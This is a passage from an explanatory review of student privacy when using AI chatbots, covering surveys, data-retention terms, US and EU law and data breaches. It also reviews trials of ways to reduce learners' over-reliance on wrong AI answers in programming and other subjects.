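How worried students seem about privacy depends heavily on whether the researcher mentions it first. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education*, surveyed students and staff in the information technology and electrical engineering faculty at the University of Oulu in Finland in May 2024. Respondents rated nine possible concerns about AI from "not concerned at all" to "very concerned". Privacy and data ownership came second in both groups, behind the quality of AI's answers.

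A larger survey suggests the same. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of students worry about data privacy, citing a 2024 international survey by the Digital Education Council. The survey drew 3,839 responses from 16 countries (Digital Education Council, *Global AI Student Survey 2024*, 2024). The Council's summary, *What Students Want* (2024), lists privacy and data security among students' greatest concerns but gives no percentage, so the 61% figure relies on the 2025 paper.

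Few students bring up privacy unprompted. For *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) interviewed 36 Greek 16-year-olds who had just spent several hours using ChatGPT in class. Four raised privacy and 21 raised accuracy. In the earlier Greek study, from May 2024, 45 students wrote about what might limit the use of AI. Five mentioned privacy and 16 mentioned accuracy.

| Source | Who answered | How privacy came up | Share concerned |
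|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 37 university students | Rating scale | 46% "very concerned" |
| Chen and colleagues | 61 university staff | Rating scale | 43% "very concerned" |
| Favero and colleagues, quoting the international survey | University students in 16 countries | Survey about AI | 61% worried |
| Sivenas | 36 secondary students | Students raised it in interviews | 11% |
| Sivenas and Maragkaki | 45 secondary students | Students raised it in written answers | 11% |

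The wording of the question can't explain the whole gap. The Greek students were younger, and their lessons had included demonstrations of ChatGPT making mistakes, which would have made them think about accuracy. But the lessons also gave them a reason to think about privacy, because both classes had to create accounts and ask ChatGPT to write a CV from their personal details. A few students were reluctant to supply those details.

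Respondents to the Oulu survey rated several concerns, including privacy, and could then list any other major ones. Five students and 15 staff did so, and privacy was not among the themes in their answers. The question asked for additional concerns, so people who had just rated privacy had less reason to repeat it. But four of the five students repeated their concern about the quality of AI's answers, which they had also just rated.

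Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, analysed 49 essays by students in Switzerland, with a median age of 17, on whether AI changes what it means to learn. When the students discussed ethics, they also left out privacy and data, writing instead about authorship and academic integrity. The essay title steered them towards learning, so this is only weak evidence that they didn't care about privacy.

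Of the Oulu students, 46% were very concerned about privacy, compared with 22% about AI's effect on creativity and 19% about its effect on social interaction. They were not just choosing the top rating out of habit, and privacy seems to have mattered more to them than some of the other items.

A rating probably measures how much people object once someone has named the issue, while an open answer measures whether they think of it unaided. The open answer is closer to the situation of a student about to paste a file into a chat window, where even a strong objection won't change what they send if it doesn't occur to them.

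*Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education*, a study for the UK government, found that parents' and pupils' trust in AI tools rose and fell during the research sessions as they heard new information and other views. Their main worry was over-reliance on AI. They were more comfortable with sharing pupils' work and data when it was anonymised or pseudonymised and clear rules governed who could receive it.

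### What learners withhold and what they send

Privacy concerns keep few students away from AI. The Oulu percentages imply that 17 of the 37 students were very concerned about privacy, but only four had not used AI for their studies in the previous six months. So at least 13 of the 17 had used it anyway. Three of the four non-users gave privacy as a reason.

Xu and Martin (2025) interviewed six experienced computing students at a UK university for *Exploring the Use of ChatGPT by Computer Science Students in Software Development*. The students said they avoided entering personal or confidential data into an assistant. They worried about leaks from a service that runs on a company's servers, and one had noticed ChatGPT retaining earlier conversations. Xu and Martin had no chat logs to compare with these accounts.

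Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed what ten students sent to a chatbot. Before the experiment, all ten said that leaving sensitive information out of the chat was one way to protect it. At least a week later, they used a copy of ChatGPT's interface to summarise texts, search contracts and draft emails. The materials contained names, addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers, and the instructions didn't mention privacy. Eight students still sent most of the sensitive details and showed no sign of considering privacy.

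The details were fictional, which may partly explain why students shared them. The researchers encouraged participants to treat them as real, but a student might still be more careful with their own social security number. The students were also doing office tasks rather than programming. Even so, the experiment shows that knowing the precaution is not enough, since the same people who had recommended leaving sensitive data out mostly put it in when they were concentrating on something else.

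Some of them also found it hard to picture where the data went. One compared ChatGPT with Google, where targeted advertisements make the use of personal data obvious, and said that with ChatGPT "it doesn't feel like your data is being used". A careless disclosure usually gives the user no sign that anything went wrong, whereas incorrect code can fail a test.

Programming instructors interviewed by Husain (2024) worried that students' personal data might reach ChatGPT, according to Zhu and colleagues. The examples in their review include one study on data privacy and 13 on academic dishonesty, which suggests that researchers in this area have given privacy little attention. Among 607 technology leaders in US schools, 62% named student data privacy as a concern about AI and 75% were very concerned about cyberattacks that use AI, according to THE Journal's *CoSN* (2026).

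### What learners would let a tutor record

Students distinguish between records of their work and records about themselves. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 secondary students in China which kinds of information an AI mathematics tutor should be allowed to use, and students could choose more than one. The survey did not cover programming courses, so the last column gives the closest records in such a course.

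| Information | Students willing to share it | Closest record in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% | Successive versions of the program |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% | Error messages and failed tests |
| Time spent stuck | 55.2% | Gaps between edits or test runs |
| Whether attention is focused | 34.8% | Eye movements, switching to other windows |
| None of these | 8.5% | None |

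About 61% of the students found help from a tutor that watches their progress mostly or completely acceptable, and only 8% found it unacceptable. Most wanted help when they got stuck partway through a problem, but only 23% wanted it when they were distracted. Their reluctance to share data about attention may therefore come partly from not wanting the help that data would make possible.

These boundaries are hard to apply to keystroke records. A three-minute pause could mean that a student is stuck on a loop or looking at a phone. Most of these students would let a tutor know about the first but not the second, and software that records one kind of pause also records the other. A school would have to restrict what the tutor collects, what it infers from the pauses, and how long it stores them.

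The survey asked about a hypothetical tutor, and students might choose differently after using a real one, because they value it more than they expected or dislike being watched more. Favero and colleagues (2025) warn that students who know a system stores everything they write may become less willing to learn by trial and error. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it matters for programming, where beginners learn a great deal from failed attempts.

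### How providers use and keep the data

The students worried most often about what happens to their data after they send it, including whether companies train models on it. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues report that ChatGPT uses people's content for training by default. Users can opt out, but studies the paper cites found that many don't know about the option or don't understand it. Only two of the paper's ten participants mentioned opting out when asked beforehand how they could protect themselves.

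School-provided accounts usually have different terms. The table summarises the main rules published by three large providers as of late 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so a learner should check the current version before relying on a figure.

| Provider | Personal account | School-provided account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains on chats unless the user opts out; normally removes deleted chats within 30 days | No training by default; the school can control retention |
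| Google (Gemini) | Uses saved chats to improve its services; deletes them after 18 months by default, but can keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years | No training or human review without permission; the school can control retention |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Lets the user allow or refuse training; can keep data for up to five years if allowed, and removes deleted chats within 30 days if refused | No training by default |

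The type of account can therefore matter more than the brand. A student whose university pays for an assistant doesn't get the protection in the last column when doing homework through a personal account. Refusing to let a company train on their conversations doesn't stop it from receiving and storing them, which it needs to do to provide the service.

One drawback of a school account is that administrators may be able to retrieve students' conversations. Students who use AI to avoid a teacher's judgement might reasonably want to know who at the university can read their questions.

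One of the ten students had a less accurate fear, believing that ChatGPT stores sensitive details in a database forever and that any other user could extract them with the right questions. Users cannot search each other's ordinary chats. The fear has some basis, because a model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training text, but this could only expose a chat that had been included in the training data. Another student had the more practical worry that anyone who obtained their password could read their old conversations.

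### What the law requires

In the United States, the main law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It covers schools and universities that receive money from the federal Department of Education. These institutions generally need written consent before disclosing personal information from a student's education records. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, after which the student gives it.

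A university can rely on an exception in FERPA to provide an assistant without asking each student for consent to share their records. The exception covers outside companies that perform a service the school would otherwise use its own staff for. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company may use them only for the agreed purpose.

FERPA restricts what schools disclose. If a student pastes an essay or a program into a personal account, the school has disclosed nothing, and FERPA does not govern what the company does with it. But a teacher who pastes in a named student's graded program may well be disclosing information from an education record.

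The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule gives additional protection to children under 13. It applies to operators of online services aimed at these children, and to operators of other services who know they are collecting such a child's data. Operators must obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Schools can sometimes consent on parents' behalf, but only for educational purposes.

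The Federal Trade Commission tightened the rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Companies also can't keep the data indefinitely. Most learners in the programming studies were university students, so the rule would not cover them. It could apply to the Scratch lesson if it were taught in the United States, because some of the children were under 13.

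The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers adults and children and applies to both companies and schools. Chen and colleagues summarise its main duties for an AI learning platform, which should collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose, tell students how it uses their data, and let them see, correct or delete it. The platform's designers must build in privacy from the start, for example by limiting which staff can open which records.

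When a university supplies the assistant, the university normally decides why and how the data will be used, and the company must follow its instructions under a contract. When a student signs up alone, the company is usually the one mainly responsible for the data. Where a service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16, though member states can lower it to 13.

A separate EU law, the AI Act, may require some educational systems to record more. Chen and colleagues conclude that a platform that assesses and profiles students would probably count as high-risk and so have to keep logs that let others trace its decisions. A tutor that helps students with exercises and also grades them would therefore have to keep enough evidence to explain a grade while collecting no more personal data than necessary.

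### Two exposures

In December 2024, an attacker used a stolen login to enter a support system at PowerSchool, whose software holds records for schools across North America. The attacker took data including names, addresses and, for some people, social security numbers and medical information. US prosecutors said the theft affected more than 60 million students. It is one of the largest known thefts of student data, and it did not involve an AI assistant. A college student in Massachusetts pleaded guilty the following year.

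ChatGPT had a smaller exposure on March 20, 2023, when a bug in open-source software let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, the first message of a new conversation. The bug also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it. This incident directly involved an AI assistant, but it affected users in general, and OpenAI did not report how many were students.

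The two cases involved different kinds of data. PowerSchool held official records that students and parents had little choice but to supply, so more careful prompting would not have protected them. ChatGPT exposed material that users had typed themselves, and a user who had left out identifying details would have had less personal information exposed. People can also expose their own chats without any attack. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues note that in 2023 Google's search engine indexed personal conversations from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

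### What reduces exposure

Students protect their data best by not sending it. They can usually replace a name, key or file path with a dummy value without changing the bug. A short example that reproduces the bug is better still, because it leaves out the rest of the project, and preparing it often helps the student find the mistake. A student who has already pasted in a working key should cancel it and create another, because someone may still have a copy after the conversation is deleted.

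Learners can also use a school account, turn off training on their data, or run a model on their own computer. A model that runs entirely on the learner's computer sends no prompts to a provider, but it will usually be smaller and may make more mistakes. These precautions follow from where the data goes, but there is much less evidence on whether learners take them.

The trial by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues offers some. After the session in which eight of ten students ignored privacy, the same students returned one to four days later for similar tasks. This time a panel opened beside the chat whenever they tried to send a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. It listed each item and offered three ways to hide it:

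- Retracting replaced the item with a label, such as "[Phone number]".
- Generalising kept only part of it, such as the year of birth.
- Faking replaced it with an invented value.

Students could also ignore the warning and send the message unchanged. With the panel, they began to reason about what to protect and withheld or disguised most of the sensitive information. Some still sent flagged details because they thought the chatbot needed them to give a good answer.

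Students seem to have remembered the lesson for at least a week. Three of the ten students mentioned masking individual details before the trial, and all ten did in a survey at least a week after the second session. Their knowledge of the chatbot's own settings did not improve. Two students mentioned opting out of model training before the trial, and only one did afterwards, even though the panel had a button for it.

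This is encouraging but far from conclusive. Every student used the chatbot without the panel first, and no group did both sessions without it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the study was about. The sample was also very small, with ten volunteers, and the follow-up survey measured what they remembered, not what they typed into ChatGPT at home.

The panel checked for six kinds of personal detail, but to protect programmers it would also need to check for API keys, passwords and user names in file paths. Researchers could test a coding version by planting fake keys and names in starter files, showing warnings to a randomly chosen group of students, and counting how many of the planted items reached the assistant. As with planted errors, the researchers would know exactly what each student had to catch.

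Only two students opened the panel's answers to common questions about privacy, and only one read any of them, so a page of guidance on a course website may not achieve much. Two students found the repeated warnings tedious. Three initially thought the panel had already hidden the details it flagged, a mistake that could lead someone to send a message with all of those details still in it.

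## Trials of ways to make learners check answers

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested a privacy panel that interrupted students only when they were about to send a specific detail, and showed them which one. Most remedies for wrong answers are instead meant to make learners more careful in general. This can backfire, because a learner who grows suspicious of everything will also reject correct answers.

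The learner in the earlier example received 100 suggestions and accepted 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 76 of the 80 right ones. If a warning made this learner reject a quarter of both the right and the wrong suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, they would accept 9 wrong suggestions, and over-reliance would fall from 60% to 45%. But they would also reject 23 right suggestions instead of 4, and under-reliance would rise from 5% to 29%. The warning would look successful in a study that counted only accepted errors, even though the learner would accept 3 fewer wrong suggestions and reject 19 more right ones.

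A good remedy therefore has to lower over-reliance without raising under-reliance. None of the main trials shows this for beginners learning to program, and several measured neither quantity:

| Remedy | Subject of the main trial | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the AI may err | School mathematics | Not measured | Not measured |
| Uncertainty expressed in every answer | Science and mathematics | Fell | Unclear, but some learners turned away from the chatbot |
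| Shorter answers | Science and mathematics | Learners detected more errors of logic | Unclear |
| Reasoning before seeing a solution | Programming | Not measured | Not measured |
| Practice at choosing between suggestions | Programming | Only within the exercise | Only within the exercise |
| Chatbots that err on purpose | Chatbot design, for children | Not measured | Not measured |
| Payment for correct answers | Film trivia, for adults | Probably fell | Not measurable, as the AI was almost always wrong |
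| Checking by a tutor before release | Economics | Not measured | Not measured |

### Warning learners in advance

Many chatbots carry a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" to encourage users to read more critically. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a similar message on 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025 (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The students solved systems of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. In each of seven classes, the researchers randomly chose 12 students to see a pop-up message that said Maddox could make mistakes and told them to think critically about his guidance. Their classmates saw a message that asked them only to read Maddox's messages carefully. Both messages appeared three times.

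Maddox made no mistakes in either version, because the researchers had written all the hints and feedback rules beforehand. Even so, the warned students asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75 for the others). Both groups made about the same number of errors. The warned students spent 18% longer on each step, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The warning changed what students did, but not clearly for the better. They may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or they may have felt less sure of themselves and relied on Maddox more. Either way, they went back to the source they had just heard might be wrong. With a language model, that would resemble asking an assistant whether its own code is correct, which was associated with the lowest quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

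The experiment can't show whether warned students catch more errors, because there were no errors to catch. It also has no results on learning, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test. Other evidence on warnings is not promising. In Virk and Liu's experiment, marketing and sales professionals saw a warning on every task and still missed serious flaws.

### Uncertain and shorter answers

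Another approach is to change the answers themselves. Most chatbots reply confidently and at length, even when they are wrong. Li and colleagues, who built the error-prone statistics chatbot, suspected that this was one reason learners reported so few of its mistakes. In a follow-up presented in April 2026, they tested two changes separately, with one chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer and another that gave shorter answers.

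Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded uncertain. This is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies reduces over-reliance, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners used the chatbot less, and learners who do that also miss its correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty more credible and keep learners who stop using the chatbot engaged with the material. Like the first study, this one was quasi-experimental.

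Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. A reader can find a flaw in reasoning from the answer alone, and a short answer leaves less text to search. Shortening an answer does not make a false statement of fact easier to recognize. In programming, a short reply might make it easier to notice a mismatch between "adds one" in an explanation and a line of code that adds two, but it would not help a student who doesn't know whether a Java interface can contain constants.

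Cutting the text further may not help. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues, 2026) studied how the length of a language model's response affects people's ability to detect errors. It found a possible advantage for medium-length responses, but concluded that changing length alone may not be enough. People's accuracy stayed high when the AI was right, which is some evidence that length did not lead them to reject correct answers.

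Shorter answers take learners no extra time to read. Constantly expressing uncertainty could take up much of their time if they respond by checking everything, and it doesn't help them decide where to start.

### What a more informative signal would need

A warning attached to every answer does not help a learner tell which answers are wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, all 100 carry the same warning. The warning can correct a learner who thought the assistant never made mistakes, but only once. After that, it can only change how suspicious the learner is of all the answers.

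A signal becomes informative when it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a tool flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 right ones. The checking rule, with the costs from its worked example and a learner who finds half the faults, then gives very different advice for the two groups:

| Signal | Answers | Wrong answers among them | Longest worthwhile check |
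|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning on every answer | 100 | 20 (20%) | 2.2 minutes |
| Flagged | 23 | 15 (65%) | 9.4 minutes |
| Not flagged | 77 | 5 (6.5%) | About 2 seconds |

These invented numbers show how such a signal could reduce both kinds of mistake. The learner can spend most of their effort on 23 answers and accept most of the others quickly. They would still miss some of the five wrong answers that weren't flagged, and might miss more of them than before if they assumed that unflagged answers were always correct.

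Learners also have to interpret the assistant's stated confidence correctly, and words convey it poorly. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A beginner who took "likely" to mean 65% would doubt the assistant too much.

A number isn't necessarily better, because it may not measure whether the program does what the exercise requires. Language models assign a probability to each piece of text they produce, and a tool can highlight the less probable pieces, but that probability reflects only how expected the text is. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of highlighting did not change programmers' behaviour, although cues that flagged likely errors could direct programmers' attention to those errors.

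Signals based only on the assistant's reply also can't reliably show that a learner has misread the task. The Auckland student who asked for a reversal instead of a sort received correct code for that request, so even a perfect measure of the model's certainty would have been reassuring. A test based on the assignment would fail and reveal the mistake.

### Asking learners to reason first

"Cognitive forcing" means making people think about a problem before they can take the AI's answer, for example by having them predict a result, commit to a choice or describe a plan. Someone who already has a plan can compare the suggestion with it, as the quickest students did in *The Widening Gap*. In experiments with AI decision aids summarised by O'Brien and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

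Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues applied it to programming in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* Their assistant, LeetCoach, runs on Google's open model Gemma 3. The developers instructed it never to provide a complete function or the main logic of a solution, even if a student demands it, and to ask about the student's own approach instead.

In a sample conversation, a student is writing a program to find the balance point of a list, the position where the numbers on either side have the same sum. The program works on one list but fails on `[2, 1, -1]`, where the balance point is the 2 because there is nothing before it and the numbers after it add up to zero. LeetCoach suggests thinking about negative numbers and about what happens when the balance point is at the very beginning. The second hint identifies the difficult case, but the student still has to find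 the faulty line.

A short quiz divided the pilot's 19 students into 9 novices and 10 advanced learners. Each student had about ten minutes for each of three related problems and worked alone on the first, with LeetCoach on the second, and alone again on the third. The novices passed slightly more tests with LeetCoach than on the first problem, and their scores rose further on the third. Both groups ran their code a little more often while using LeetCoach and less often afterwards.

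The novices' gains, described as substantial in the paper's abstract, were not statistically significant. The trial also had no control group, so the students may have improved simply because they had just practised on two similar problems. The ten-minute limit obscures much of the extra time students needed. A student who could have had a finished program in a minute had to spend the session working one out.

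Tran-Le and colleagues did not measure reliance on wrong answers. LeetCoach makes it hard to accept faulty code because it supplies so little code, but a learner can still follow a bad hint. Learners can also lose time if they need a direct answer and can't get one, much as they would if they rejected a right answer.

Other versions of the idea eventually give students the code. Tran-Le and colleagues describe one technique in which learners step through AI-generated code and predict the values of its variables. In another, learners work out the algorithm before the tool reveals each line. Both techniques improved students' performance on similar tasks, though researchers still disagree about whether the gains justify the extra mental effort.

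*Knowledge Markers*, a paper on the design of programming courses, describes a trial with a larger difference between groups. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) gives these results for three groups of 26 learners:

| Access to AI | Learners who succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 18 (69%) |
| Only when they could explain their intentions | 16 (62%) |
| Unsupervised | 6 (23%) |

The gap between the two AI groups is too large to be easily explained by chance. It suggests that requiring learners to explain can prevent much of the harm from unrestricted use, but the group with no AI did at least as well. Success also doesn't measure reliance, because a learner could succeed by rejecting wrong suggestions or by understanding the task well enough not to need any.

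### Practice at choosing between suggestions

Students could also practise rejecting bad suggestions before they meet them in real work. MacNeil, Prather and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Responsible AI Use Through Negative Expertise*, built a quiz for this purpose that looks like a code editor with automatic suggestions. At each step, the student has limited time and attempts to choose the correct continuation of a program from three options.

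The title refers to computer scientist Marvin Minsky's argument that thinking well requires knowing what not to think. Programming courses mostly teach what works. MacNeil and colleagues argue that students also need to learn why a plausible line of code is wrong, since editor suggestions can mislead them and cause long debugging cycles.

A follow-up in August 2026, *Scaffolding Autocomplete* (Prather, MacNeil and colleagues), compared two versions of the exercise, one that showed students a single suggestion at a time and one that showed several. Students performed better with a single suggestion, but 68% wrote afterwards that they preferred several because comparing suggestions made them slow down and think about the line, the purpose of the program and the value of planning.

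The format may explain part of the difference in performance, because a student who guesses has a one-in-two chance of being right when accepting or rejecting a single line, but a one-in-three chance when choosing from three. The students' preference is also hard to interpret, because they may have learned more from the harder version or only felt that they did.

This kind of exercise has an advantage over most of the other remedies because students must recognise right suggestions as well as wrong ones, and will fail if they distrust everything. But quiz scores don't measure what students do later in an ordinary editor, where nobody has told them to look for a fault and they may see only one suggested line, with no alternatives to compare. To test whether the practice carries over, researchers could give trained and untrained students a tool like Clover a few weeks later and compare how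 many planted and ordinary lines each group accepts.

### Chatbots that err on purpose

Some teachers and designers put errors into the assistant itself, as Pădurean and colleagues did when they gave the Auckland students planted bugs to repair. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In one mode, the student gives instructions in plain language and the AI writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review. There is a reason behind the design, but so far no evidence that it works.

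In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) used deliberate errors in lessons with 115 children aged about 8 to 18. The children built their own chatbots by writing a purpose, a personality and rules. When a child tested a chatbot, a separate model graded the instructions for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any of these scored low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to include a serious factual error while keeping it fluent. The screen did not show this, and the children could not turn it off.

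To check an answer, the children could send it to another model or ask two models the same question side by side. A slider set how confident the chatbot sounded, and a separate bar showed a confidence score for each answer. The researchers kept the two apart to show children that a confident tone is a matter of style.

The older children rated their awareness of false AI answers higher after the lessons than before. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody tested whether the children could pick out a wrong answer or would still accept a right one. The lessons took 6 to 13 hours, depending on the age group, though they covered much more than errors.

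This design could mislead children into thinking that a well-written prompt guarantees a correct answer, because the planted errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough. In the Tartu results, assistants made mistakes even when given complete task descriptions.

Some children also had an unexpected idea of trust. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the middle-school students made, 10 gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student considered both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including one designed to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. A questionnaire about trust would be a poor measure of whether this child expected correct answers.

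### Paying for correct answers

If the checking rule is right, higher stakes should make learners more careful, as higher pay did in the maze experiments. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this prediction in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), using advice that was nearly always wrong. Their participants were adults recruited online, not programmers. They answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the researchers chose because a language model was likely to get them wrong.

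Participants answered six questions and could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table shows the share of correct answers among people who had AI advice:

| Experiment | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, rule stated once | 10% | 17% |
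| Advice on request, reminder with each question | 11% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% |

Averaged over the three experiments, people with access to bad AI advice got about 9% of answers right. Payment, which meant that wrong answers cost them money, raised this to about 16%. That was still well below the 27% or 28% that people without AI got right with no payment.

Payment made participants ask for advice slightly less often. In the experiment with reminders, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions. Participants with AI declined to answer 8% of questions when paid, up from 2%, while paid participants without AI declined 41%. By these figures, an average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, compared with nothing for someone who declined every question.

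In the experiments, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Payment did not significantly lower confidence with AI.

These results show that small stakes can reduce over-reliance a little, but not how they affect under-reliance, because there were almost no right answers to reject. With a coding assistant that is usually right, a penalty for errors might make students reject good code. The penalty might also have a larger effect than in the film quiz, because students can run a program and see what it does. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere, so we don't know how much time they spent checking.

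### Checking before release

All these remedies leave the checking to the learner, who is often the person least able to do it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort needed to separate usable AI output from the rest before learning from it. They argue that this burden is heaviest for weaker students, and they studied what happened when a tutor took it on instead.

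In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half of a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university used Google's NotebookLM to produce a ten-minute podcast, a set of common questions and a study guide for each week's topic. NotebookLM works from documents that the user uploads. The first drafts were usable, but not good enough to release. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course materials and revised or regenerated whatever was vague or didn't fit. Students received the material labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

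The first half of the course had no such material, and neither half had any the year before. Dang and Nguyen therefore compared how the gap in marks between the two halves changed from one year to the next, using 340 marks from 170 students. On a 50-mark scale, students with the material scored 2.34 marks higher than that comparison predicted. The share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for UK degrees, was 24.7 percentage points lower than predicted. About three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

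The change at the 60% boundary remained when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring students of the earlier year, but the average gain did not. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half of the course to the half with new material. More fundamentally, no students received the same material unchecked, so weaker students might have gained just as much from extra podcasts and study guides that no tutor had read.

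The study didn't count how often students accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, but interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest how labeling material as checked might affect both. Students treated the label as a reason to use material they would otherwise have doubted, but they still questioned what they read. Unlike a warning on every answer, the label distinguishes checked material from unchecked material.

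Having a teacher check the AI's answers moves that work from the learner to the teacher. This is efficient for a study guide, which one person can check for a whole class, but not for a chat, where every student gets a different answer. At one minute each, a tutor would need over 330 hours to check the replies to the 20,000 or more questions that students asked in Liu and colleagues' study, and students would have to wait for their answers. A tutor in a hurry would also miss things, as the busy teachers in Van Mullem and colleagues' study did.

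Programming teachers can take on part of the checking by writing a good set of tests for an exercise. They have to write the tests only once, and every student can then run them on whatever code the assistant produces. The tests won't check the assistant's explanations, and students who are always given tests get little practice in deciding what to test.
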